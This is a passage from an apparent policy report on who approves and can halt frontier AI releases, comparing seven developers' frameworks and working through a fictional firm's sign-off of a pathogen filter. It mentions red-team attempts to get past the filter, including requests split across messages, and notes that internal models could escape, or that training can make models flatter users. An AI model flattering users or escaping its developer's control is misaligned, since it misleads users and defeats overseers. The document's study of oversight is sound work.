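Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations involving "highly capable" models. It defines these as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that contribute to a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at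 least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic used to justify the change, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic itself also judges the evidence about its competitors, and concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

In April, version 3.1 made it clearer that the company may pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Anthropic (2026) said in its changelog that this was already true of version 3.0. The clarification allows the officers to pause but does not require them to.

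The February change gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer more discretion. Previously, a chief executive who wanted to proceed without adequate safeguards would have needed the board's approval to change the policy. Now the two officers may proceed if they judge that the benefits justify the risks, and they must involve the board and the Trust only when marginal risk plays a major role in that judgement.

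Chris Painter, policy director at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, told *Time* he worried that the loss of fixed thresholds could let danger increase gradually, without a single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause, during which it could lose its place among the leading developers, and weaker against a delay of a few weeks to repair a safeguard. The old commitment required both short and long delays.

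### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep investors' interests from overriding the company's public mission. The Trust's main power is to elect directors. Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's article that month on the company's share structure, the Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders hold a single share, through a company, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

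Public shareholders will therefore have almost no say in who runs the company. This protects the board from investors who want faster releases, but it leaves few outsiders able to intervene if the founders and trustees make bad decisions.

The Trust's influence on any one release is mostly indirect. It can elect directors who might replace the chief executive, but Anthropic could release a model long before that happened.

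Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs it, and a large enough majority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic, which regarded the Trust as an experiment, had called this provision a failsafe when it announced the Trust. According to Fortune, the Trust's power to elect directors has no end date but can still be amended.

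Version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, gave the Trust the power to require an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trustees must approve them. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. The company must also brief the trustees regularly on training, test results and safeguards.

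Anthropic must commission a review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust, the board, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each decide alone that the omissions are this serious, but Anthropic determines whether the model is highly capable.

An outside review cannot block a model, though it can embarrass the company. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the officers may already have acted on their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the outside review before the board and the Trust conduct theirs, and may later require this.

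The board also only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them. The people whom a commitment restrains can therefore propose removing it, although the Trust elects most of the directors who must agree.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, gives all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone they designate. This person decides whether to release a model and accepts the residual risk.

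OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and the Critical threshold if it could open a new route. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

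At OpenAI, staff write a report on the model's capabilities and, if the model crosses a threshold, another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones. The chief executive then decides whether to release the model.

The group cannot delay that decision by withholding its advice, because OpenAI states that leadership may decide without it. When it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model, the group alone decides.

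The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a company spokesperson said that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance" of safety under the group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years. The chair rotates, so someone else may hold the position now.

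This arrangement makes clear who is responsible for a release, as NASA's rule on accepting risk does. But at OpenAI the same person chooses the advisers, decides whether to follow their advice and is responsible for the company's commercial success. At Tarnbrook, the arrangement would let Helen overrule Imran without anyone else's signature. There would still be a record, because OpenAI's rules require the company to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendations.

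The advice also depends on the staff who prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

### The committee that can halt an OpenAI release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is above the chief executive. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. An agreement with the state of California gives the committee stronger powers.

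In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The original nonprofit controls this company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the restructuring, and they used this power to obtain commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the Safety and Security Committee part of the nonprofit and gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model, even one within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

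On safety and security issues, the agreement also requires directors to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests, so lost revenue would not be a proper reason to vote against a delay. The rule covers decisions by the company's board and by members of the committee, so it does not clearly cover a chief executive who approves a launch without taking it to the board.

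The committee's power is harder to remove than it would be if it rested on a voluntary pledge. Neither side can end the agreement alone, a San Francisco court can hear disputes about it, and the nonprofit must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. The nonprofit also appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

However, the two organisations have mostly the same directors, so most members of the nonprofit's board are overseeing themselves when they oversee the company's board. In September 2026, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only director of the nonprofit who was not also a director of the company, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public.

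The attorneys general anticipated this problem. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. California set a matching condition. By September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not designated the second of these directors, though it had appointed two new directors, each to both boards.

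The committee had four members in late 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left it the year before, which Fortune (2025) reported as a step towards more independence. Kolter told reporters that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". "Request" understates the committee's authority under the agreement, which allows it to require a halt. Kolter later testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback, so the difference between requesting and requiring may not have mattered in practice.

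Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can supervise a company of OpenAI's size. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have staff to support them. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Outsiders cannot tell which decisions reach the committee or how it examines them, though none of this proves that the committee is weak.

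### OpenAI's second framework and its rules for training

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose residual risk is unacceptable. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for further development, internal use or release, but the document does not name the approver. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details.

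Under OpenAI's new framework, the company's lawyers oversee updates to the document, and the company presents important changes to the Safety and Security Committee. For EU purposes, the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. By its reading, OpenAI left out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold, and no longer makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The old framework also applied to internal models more broadly. These omissions matter because only the new framework is enforceable under SB 53. OpenAI responds that the two frameworks together describe its practices, and that it will keep using the older one where that framework goes beyond legal requirements.

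Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance documents. A footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy refers readers to those documents for laws such as SB 53. Both companies therefore describe their fullest decision procedures in documents they treat as voluntary.

OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, because the 2025 text does not specify which safeguards a Critical model needs. The Safety Advisory Group therefore had no written standard for judging those safeguards. OpenAI responded with new safeguards, including monitoring that raised computing costs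 by about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Under the guidelines, several senior leaders would review the case, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Each reviewer, such as the head of research, the safety lead or the chief scientist, should be able to veto the run.

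Such a veto would be much stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to advise. The leaders who run the training should also answer for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the training run should pause automatically.

OpenAI has started applying these guidelines but expects to revise them. It is unclear how a veto over training would fit with the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive makes all final decisions.

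### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

This account of the five companies is based on the frameworks they published in 2025. Meta has since announced a successor to its framework, called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and SB 53 has come into force, so some details may have changed.

**Google DeepMind** leaves the decision to a committee but does not specify which one. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability needs a safety case, which an "appropriate" corporate governance body must find adequate before the model is released. The February 2025 edition listed the company's AGI Safety Council as one example of such a body. The September edition extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The company also aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated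 risk to public safety. Leaving the committee unspecified suits a large company with many products, but outsiders cannot tell who approved or refused a particular model.

**Microsoft** gives the decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive the test results with a recommendation, which must include arguments that the safeguards are adequate and the benefits outweigh the residual risk. Microsoft also commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Its existing internal audit and board oversight cover the framework, which gives the board no specific role in approving a model.

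**Meta** relied on a "leadership team" whose members it did not identify. Research and product teams assessed the residual risk, with other reviewers as needed. The leadership team could approve the release, ask for more information or require further safeguards, but the thresholds limited its choices. Meta would not release a model that it rated as high risk, and would stop developing one that it rated as critical while it looked for safeguards. It would also restrict internal access to a small number of people. The rule on training and internal use was clear, but Meta rated the models itself.

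**Amazon** is more specific about who is told when a model exceeds a critical threshold. The evaluation team reports this to the senior vice president for the team that built the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. The senior vice president has an interest in the launch, so it helps that the security officer and lawyers receive the same report.

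**xAI**, Elon Musk's AI company, set numerical limits for some test results in its framework but did not name anyone who approves a release. It intended to appoint a "risk owner" to reduce each major area of risk, such as cybersecurity. In an emergency, the company might notify law enforcement or temporarily shut down a system, but the framework did not name the person who would decide this. A risk owner could therefore be responsible for reducing a risk without having the authority to stop the model that creates it.

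### The seven companies compared

The table shows whether each public document assigns a power to a person, a committee or other group, or nobody. For OpenAI, it also includes the agreement with California.

| Company | Recommends | Decides | Can stop or delay | Can override | Learns of the decision | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Group: staff specialists | Two people: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust | Either person, by withholding approval | Nobody named | Board, Trust and staff; the public, with redactions | Covers both, with some internal use reviewed afterwards |
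| OpenAI | Committee: Safety Advisory Group | Person: chief executive or delegate | Committee: Safety and Security Committee | Committee, or the full board | The committee; staff on request; the public in summary | Training at the Critical level; major internal agents |
| Google DeepMind | Nobody named | Committee: an "appropriate" governance body | The same committee | Nobody named | Governments, for some serious risks | Tests during development; some large-scale internal use |
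| Microsoft | Nobody named | People: executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | The same people | Nobody named | Nobody named, apart from general board oversight | Tests and possible pause during development; no separate rule for internal use |
| Meta (2025) | Group: research and product teams | Group: unnamed leadership team | The same group | Nobody named | Nobody named | Covers both |
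| Amazon | Group: evaluation team | Group: senior leadership | The same group | Nobody named | Three named functions, if a model exceeds a threshold; the public at launch | Tests during training; no separate rule for internal use |
| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Law enforcement, in an emergency | Little on either |

"Nobody named" means only that the public document does not identify who holds the role. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of the fuller safety framework that the EU Code requires, and other signatories may also have given the AI Office more detail than they have published. A regulator may therefore know who can stop a model at a company whose public framework names nobody, but customers and the public do not. A new employee who finds that a model has failed a test may not know either.

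The table's entries are least consistent for internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate controls for research, internal deployment and external release, including alignment tests and close monitoring of models that staff use. A company can have many such controls without deciding who may switch off an internal model. That decision is becoming more urgent as developers hand more of their research to internal models, because a model can cause damage inside the company, or escape from it, before anyone asks permission to release it.

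## How does a risk control get approved, step by step?

Most of the leading developers name an approver in some form, but a company can do this without specifying what that person must see before signing. Risk management standards address this with an ordered series of steps. ISO 14971, for makers of medical devices, has covered the whole process since 2000. Its current edition is *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which ISO confirmed in March 2025. The counterpart for high-risk AI is CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18228, which was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November 2026.

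Neither standard applies to Tarnbrook's language model, because it is neither a medical device nor, by itself, a high-risk system. But ISO allows makers of other products to use its process as guidance, and Pavel's filter against pathogen requests can go through the same steps. The table matches the clauses of the two standards and shows who might act at Tarnbrook.

| Step | ISO 14971 | prEN 18228 | At Tarnbrook |
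|---|---|---|---|
| Write the policy for setting limits | 4.2 | 4.2.2 | Helen |
| Set the limits for this product | 4.4 | 4.4 | Helen |
| Identify the risk and estimate its size | 5 | 6 | Pavel and Joan |
| Compare the risk with the limit | 6 | 7 | Imran |
| Choose a measure | 7.1 | 9.1 | Pavel |
| Build the measure and verify it | 7.2 | 9.2 | Pavel builds, Joan verifies |
| Judge the residual risk | 7.3 | 9.3 | Imran compares it with the limit, Helen accepts it |
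| Check that nothing is missing | 7.6 | 9.4 | Imran |
| Judge all the residual risks together | 8 | 10 | Helen |
| Review the work before release | 9 | 11 | Imran |

Under ISO 14971, people with the appropriate authority sign a report at the end of the process. EN 18286 requires the organisation to name a role that approves the risk control measures themselves. Neither standard has a clause called "approval".

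### Setting the limit before the test

Under both standards, the company sets its limit early. Van Vroonhoven, who led the ISO 14971 working group, explains the order in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. Top management first writes a policy on how the company decides which risks are acceptable, taking account of regulations, the state of the art and the known concerns of the people affected. The company then derives criteria for the particular product and puts them in its risk management plan. This helps to keep the later evaluation objective, because if Tarnbrook chose its limit after seeing Joan's 9%, somebody would suggest 10% so that the result passed.

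Clause 4.4 of CEN-CENELEC's draft covers both establishing and updating the criteria. Companies need to revise limits as they learn more, but Tarnbrook should bar any revision while a measure is waiting for approval.

Tarnbrook also needs to define what its 1% limit measures. Suppose its plan says that fewer than 1% of a skilled tester's attempts may succeed, with 95% confidence. Joan's 200 attempts were enough to show that the filter failed, but too few to show that it passed. Even with no successes, the true rate could have been as high as 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, she needs about 300 attempts with no successes, or about 775 with three. An approver who doesn't know this might accept a test with no successes even though it was too small.

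The success rate is also only part of the risk. Van Vroonhoven describes an optional way to split the probability of harm, P, into two factors:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. At Tarnbrook, the hazardous situation is a malicious user getting past the filter, and harm follows only if the answer is usable and the user acts on it. Joan's test helps estimate P1, but it measures single attempts, and a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 9% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 61% (1 − 0.91^10). At 1% per attempt, that chance is about 10%, and at 0.3% it is about 3%. Tarnbrook therefore also needs to limit how often one person can try.

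### Choosing, building and verifying the measure

ISO 14971 ranks the options for controlling a risk. The best option is to design the danger out of the product. If that is not possible, the maker adds a protective measure, such as a cover or an alarm. If that does not reduce the risk enough, the maker gives users warnings, instructions or training. Clause 9.1 of the European draft also sets out a hierarchy.

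For Tarnbrook, designing the danger out might mean removing the relevant biology from the training data so that the model would output less of it, but five days before launch is too late for that. Pavel's filter is a protective measure. A warning in the terms of use would be the weakest option, because the people Tarnbrook is worried about would ignore it.

The maker must then verify that the measure is in place and, separately, that it works. Joan's attempts test whether the filter works, but not whether it is running on every server. If engineers have switched it off for one group of customers, it does not protect anyone from that group.

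A measure can also create new risks, and ISO 14971 has a clause on checking for them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety documents for frontier AI, gives an example. Developers use people's ratings of answers to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but this can also make the model more likely to flatter users. Pavel's retrained filter might block harmless questions from biology students, so Joan should test for that too.

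### Judging the residual risk

After verification, the company estimates the risk again and compares it with the limit. If the risk is still too high, the company adds or improves measures. If no further reduction is practicable, ISO 14971 allows the company to gather evidence on whether the product's benefits outweigh the residual risk. If they do not, the company can change the product or narrow its intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. Otherwise, van Vroonhoven writes, "development must be abandoned".

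The European draft has no separate clause on weighing benefits against risks. This may make it harder for the provider of a hiring tool to argue that faster recruitment justifies some discrimination.

In safety-critical industries, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the risk owner or duty holder makes this judgement and either accepts the residual risk or spends more on reducing it. The paper finds that frontier developers make such choices only implicitly, through the documents they publish and the models they release. Tarnbrook can make the choice explicit by recording Helen's acceptance of the residual risk separately from Imran's approval of the filter.

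### Dividing the work

Letting Pavel set the limit, run the test and approve the result would save Tarnbrook time, because he knows the filter better than anyone, but it would leave nobody in a position to notice two possible problems. Someone who builds a measure and also sets its limit can choose a limit the measure already meets. Pavel is also likely to test the filter against the attacks he had in mind when he designed it, and those did not include requests split across several messages.

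Preferably, Joan should not approve the filter either. She would be judging whether her own test was adequate, and might not notice that 200 attempts were too few. Letting her approve it is less dangerous than letting Pavel do so, because she gains nothing if the filter passes.

A firm of three can still separate the most important tasks. The founder sets the limit and accepts the residual risk, an engineer builds the measure, and the third person tests and approves it. In a firm of two, the founder can set the limit and approve the measure, provided the limit is dated before the test, and an outside tester can verify the measure. For risks to fundamental rights, CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 lists review by independent experts as one way to verify a measure. In any firm, the person who built a measure should not approve it or be the only one to verify it.

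The drawback of separation is that Imran will never know the filter as well as Pavel does, so he might approve a bad filter if its report is well written. He therefore needs the right to question Pavel and Joan directly, and enough knowledge to ask useful questions.

### The approving role

Under the draft of EN 18286, Tarnbrook must keep evidence that its approver, Imran, is competent. He has to understand how attackers probe models and how many attempts a test needs, but he does not have to be able to build a filter. If he lacks this knowledge, Tarnbrook should train him or appoint someone else.

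Before Imran decides, he should see Joan's full report, including the attempts that succeeded and the methods she had no time to try. He also needs the results on any new risks, objections from staff in their own words, and confirmation of which version Joan tested. Joan should send all of this to him directly, because the manager who promised the release date might shorten it.

Imran needs to be able to answer yes, no, or yes with conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Meta's 2025 rules for such decisions at 75% and asked for more detail on who decides and when. The options for Meta's leadership team did not include a plain refusal, although the company's thresholds could rule out a release. An approver who can only ask for more work will face the same request a week later, with more pressure to agree.

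A condition should be specific enough for someone else to check, with a person responsible for it and a deadline. "Suspend any account after ten blocked requests" is specific enough, unlike "monitor misuse closely". If the deadline falls after the launch, Helen should explicitly accept the risk of the company operating without the measure until the deadline.

Tarnbrook should name Imran's deputy in advance and require the same competence of them. Otherwise a manager in a hurry will ask whoever is available to approve the measure. The deputy should not be able to approve something Imran has refused unless there is new evidence, because managers could otherwise wait until he is on holiday and ask again. If both are away, the measure cannot be approved until one of them returns.

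An approval should also expire. Attackers discover new methods, so a test result becomes less informative over time even if nobody changes the filter. The right period depends on how quickly the threat changes. Three months is reasonable for a filter that people attack every day, and a year might be enough for the hiring tool. Tarnbrook must decide in advance what happens on the expiry date, such as restricting the model to vetted customers, because otherwise the service will continue under an expired approval.

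Some events should reopen an approval before it expires. ISO 14971 requires makers to actively collect information after a product goes on sale. They must review their risk management file if they discover a new hazard, or if they find that a risk is no longer acceptable, that the benefits no longer outweigh the overall risk, or that the state of the art has changed. The last condition would apply if a competitor published a much better filter.

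For an AI model, the list should also include a new version of the model or filter, permission for customers to retrain the model, and access to new tools. The AI Act's "substantial modification" is too high a threshold for this purpose. It covers only changes that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affect legal compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. Pavel could retrain the filter without meeting that definition, and nobody would know from Joan's earlier result how the new version performs.

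### Checking that the measure stays in place

After a measure is approved, someone must oversee its implementation for as long as the product is in use. The overseer checks that the approved version of the filter is running, that it covers every customer, and that people are meeting the conditions. These checks require access to live systems and logs more than expertise in pathogens.

Clause 5.3 of the draft of EN 18286 gives both tasks to one role, so Imran could hold that role and delegate the daily checks to Tarnbrook's compliance manager, though he would still be accountable for them. If he did the checks himself, he would be looking for evidence that his own approval was a mistake. The compliance manager also needs instructions for what to do if they find the filter switched off at night. Waiting until morning to call Imran is too slow, so the compliance manager should be able to have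 the on-call engineer restore the filter or suspend the service.

### A working precedent: the clinical safety officer

England's health service already requires a named person to sign off the safety of health software. Standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, such as electronic patient records, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use it. Each manufacturer and each organisation using the software must have a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who reviews the risks, ensures that the organisation manages them before the system goes live, and gives what NHS England calls "clinical sign-off". The officer combines approval with much of the oversight. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* notes that ISO 14971 asks for clinical professionals in the risk management team but does not require such an officer.

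The officer bases the decision on a safety case, an evidence-based argument that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For Pavel's filter, the objective is a success rate below 1%, and the evidence is Joan's test. The argument explains why her attempts resemble those of real attackers. The scope might be limited to the model on Tarnbrook's own servers, because anyone who downloaded the parameters could run it without the filter.

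*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, contrasts safety cases with compliance-based approaches, in which people assume a technology is safe if it follows specific technical standards. A completed checklist would show that Tarnbrook had a filter and had tested it, but in a safety case Tarnbrook would have to explain why the test result makes the release acceptably safe. The approver could then challenge that reasoning.

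The manufacturer must share its clinical safety case report with the organisation that will use the software. That organisation must then make its own assessment, even if hundreds of others have assessed the same product, because a system that is safe in one ward can be dangerous in another with different equipment or staff. If AI companies followed this process, a hospital that bought access to Tarnbrook's model would receive the safety case and sign off on its own use of the model.

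Professional registration gives the signature some weight because a clinician who signs recklessly may have to answer to a professional body. But the standard does not say the registration must be British. In its blog post *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), the consultancy Safehand doubts that someone who has no knowledge of the NHS and cannot practise in Britain should oversee a safety assessment there. AI has no equivalent profession, so Imran could lose his job for a reckless approval but not a licence.

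Although DCB0129 and DCB0160 are called "mandatory", health bodies must currently only "have regard to" them, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with such standards and extended it to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions to use these powers. Version 4.2 of DCB0129, from 2018, is still current. The consultation on revising it closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*.

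### Tarnbrook's signed record

Suppose Joan reports her result on 5 March 2027, and the launch is planned for 10 March. Imran refuses to approve the filter that day, and Helen agrees to postpone the launch. Pavel retrains the filter from 6 to 8 March so that it reads whole conversations. Joan makes 1,000 new attempts from 9 to 11 March, and three succeed, a rate of 0.3%. She can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.8%.

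Imran signs on 12 March, and Tarnbrook launches the model that day, two days late. His record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Measure | Pathogen filter, version 2 |
| Limit | Fewer than 1% of a skilled tester's attempts succeed, with 95% confidence; Helen set this on 14 January 2027 |
| Earlier decision | Imran refused version 1 on 5 March: 18 of 200 attempts succeeded (9%) |
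| Test result | 3 of 1,000 attempts succeeded (0.3%; upper bound 0.8%) |
| New risk | The filter blocks 26 of 2,000 harmless biology questions (1.3%); the limit is 2% |
| Scope | The model on Tarnbrook's own servers, with no retraining by customers |
| Condition 1 | The service suspends any account after ten blocked requests; the compliance manager confirms this before launch |
| Condition 2 | Joan makes 300 attempts with new methods each month; if four or more succeed, the approval lapses |
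| Decision | Imran approves with conditions, 12 March 2027 |
| Residual risk | Helen accepts it, 12 March 2027 |
| Expiry | 10 June 2027; without a new approval, only vetted customers keep access |
| Reopens early if | Tarnbrook changes the model or filter, widens the scope, or confirms that a real user got past the filter |

The conditions reduce the remaining risk but do not remove it. An attacker who makes ten attempts, each with a 0.3% chance of success, has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once, but one who opens twenty accounts gets 200 attempts and a 45% chance. Joan's monthly test would detect a rise to 3% about 98% of the time. It would miss a rise to just over 1% about two times in three, so Tarnbrook still needs the larger test before the approval expires. All these figures assume that Joan's methods are as good as real attackers' methods, and the safety case has to include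 an argument for that assumption.

The record also protects Imran. If someone gets past the filter in April, investigators can see what he knew, what he required and whether the compliance manager checked it.

### Does sign-off become a formality?

Critics of sign-off argue that busy approvers will eventually sign whatever they are sent, and that their signatures make an unsafe product look safe. The best evidence on this comes from the English health service, because its organisations have had to appoint clinical safety officers for years.

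For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, asking how many digital technologies they were using and which ones had safety case reports. The organisations that answered reported 14,747 deployments. Of the deployments with data on assurance, 17.3% had reports under both standards and 70.1% had no documented assurance. Sixteen organisations had no documented assurance for any of their technologies, and nobody monitors compliance centrally.

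These figures show that organisations often skip the sign-off or cannot find it. They do not show whether the officers who signed had read the evidence carefully. A missing document does not prove that a product is dangerous, but without it the hospital cannot show why it considered the product safe.

A follow-up analysis suggests that one reason is the officers' limited time. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, a press release from August 2026, reports that organisations had the equivalent of one full-time officer on average, and NHS trusts had 1.3. Trusts in the earlier study used an average of 107 technologies, or about 82 for each full-time officer. With 220 working days in a year, an officer would have less than three days for each technology. Comments from the organisations suggested that even this overstates the time available.

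Eleven organisations had made the role part of a senior leader's job. The researchers point out that this makes safety more visible to the leadership but gives the work to the people with the least time for it. Anthropic similarly appointed its chief science officer as Responsible Scaling Officer. A frontier developer approves far fewer products than a hospital, but each safety case is longer and less familiar. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges the criticism that such documents can create false assurance because they are very hard to write well or review effectively.

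More time is the most obvious remedy. The researchers want a professional career path for clinical safety officers, with levels of competence, and NHS England's consultation asked whether officers need protected time. Requiring fewer signatures would have a similar effect. In NHS England's 11 focus groups in 2025, participants widely supported stricter requirements for high-risk technologies and lighter ones for the rest. At Tarnbrook, Imran would then approve the pathogen filter himself and leave someone else to approve minor changes to the chat window.

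Outside checks are another remedy, because an approver with plenty of time can still be careless. The focus groups called for better tracking of compliance and clearer consequences, and the researchers propose that the Care Quality Commission, England's health and care regulator, should enforce the standards. This would help most with missing sign-offs, because an inspector can easily see whether a safety case exists but would need much longer to judge whether the approver understood it.

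*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) addresses that problem with questions for the decision-maker. They cover which claims in the safety case could be removed without changing the decision, what the decision-maker does not fully grasp, how the decision would change if people used the system more widely than the case allows, and what the most likely misjudgement would be if the decision proved unsafe six months later. The paper accepts that decision-makers must sometimes defer to technical staff, but asks what the decision-makers would do if those staff had not understood a risk either.

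Imran could answer the first question by saying that his decision depends on Joan's 1,000 attempts and the limit of ten blocked requests, and that he would have signed without the figures on biology students. If he could not tell which claims his decision depends on, he would be signing because he trusts Joan. That may be reasonable, but it should be recorded as his reason. Good answers would not prove that his decision was right, and an approver could rehearse them.

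Tarnbrook could also test the process by occasionally giving Imran a file with a deliberate flaw, such as a clean result from only 200 attempts. If he approves it, the company learns before an attacker does that his review offers less protection than it thought.

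## Can an engineer or tester stop the work?

Joan ran the test, so she learned before Imran or Helen that the pathogen filter had failed. People in her position can usually stop a small piece of work, such as a single change to the code, without asking anyone, but stopping a release is harder. The safety frameworks of the seven leading developers give the power to halt or delay a model to executives, committees or unnamed leadership groups. None expressly gives it to an engineer or tester.

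Car factories and offshore oil platforms give their most junior staff the power to stop work. Their rules show how a company can arrange this, and researchers have studied whether workers in hazardous industries use the power.

### Five ways to stop work in an AI company

The table shows common arrangements, though companies differ.

| Action | Who can usually do it | Who can usually undo it |
|---|---|---|
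| Block a code change | The engineer who reviews it; an automated test | The reviewer, after a correction; a senior engineer with administrator rights |
| Fail a release check | The tester who runs it; the release software | The owner of the check, after a retest; a manager who can grant an exception |
| Halt a training run | The engineer on duty for the computing cluster; the head of the training team | The training team, by restarting from the last checkpoint |
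| Roll back a deployed model | The engineer on duty for the service | The product team, by putting the new model back |
| Disable a feature | The engineer on duty; the product team | The product team |

Engineers keep a company's code in a shared repository, and a change normally enters the main version only after a second engineer approves it. A reviewer can therefore block a change by withholding approval. This is the most common way to stop software work, and it takes no courage because reviewers send changes back every day.

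A release check is a test that a model must pass before the release software will put it into service. If Tarnbrook has set up Joan's test this way, a result of 9% against a limit of 1% will hold the launch until somebody acts. If she only emails the same result, she can't stop the launch herself, and it will go ahead unless somebody reads the email and intervenes.

An engineer can roll back a model by directing customers' requests to the previous version, which the company keeps ready on its servers. Someone can disable a feature without releasing new software by changing a setting that the program reads while running. Both can be done within minutes. Engineers on duty routinely take these steps when a service crashes or slows down, and their managers expect them to act first and explain later.

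The engineer on duty may not notice a safety failure as they would a crash. If a user gets past Pavel's filter, the model still returns a fluent answer at normal speed, and nothing on the engineer's screen looks unusual. Joan would know about the failure, but she may not have the access to roll the model back, and the engineer who has that access wouldn't know to use it. Tarnbrook could address this with a written instruction that the engineer on duty must roll back the model when Joan reports a failure above the limit.

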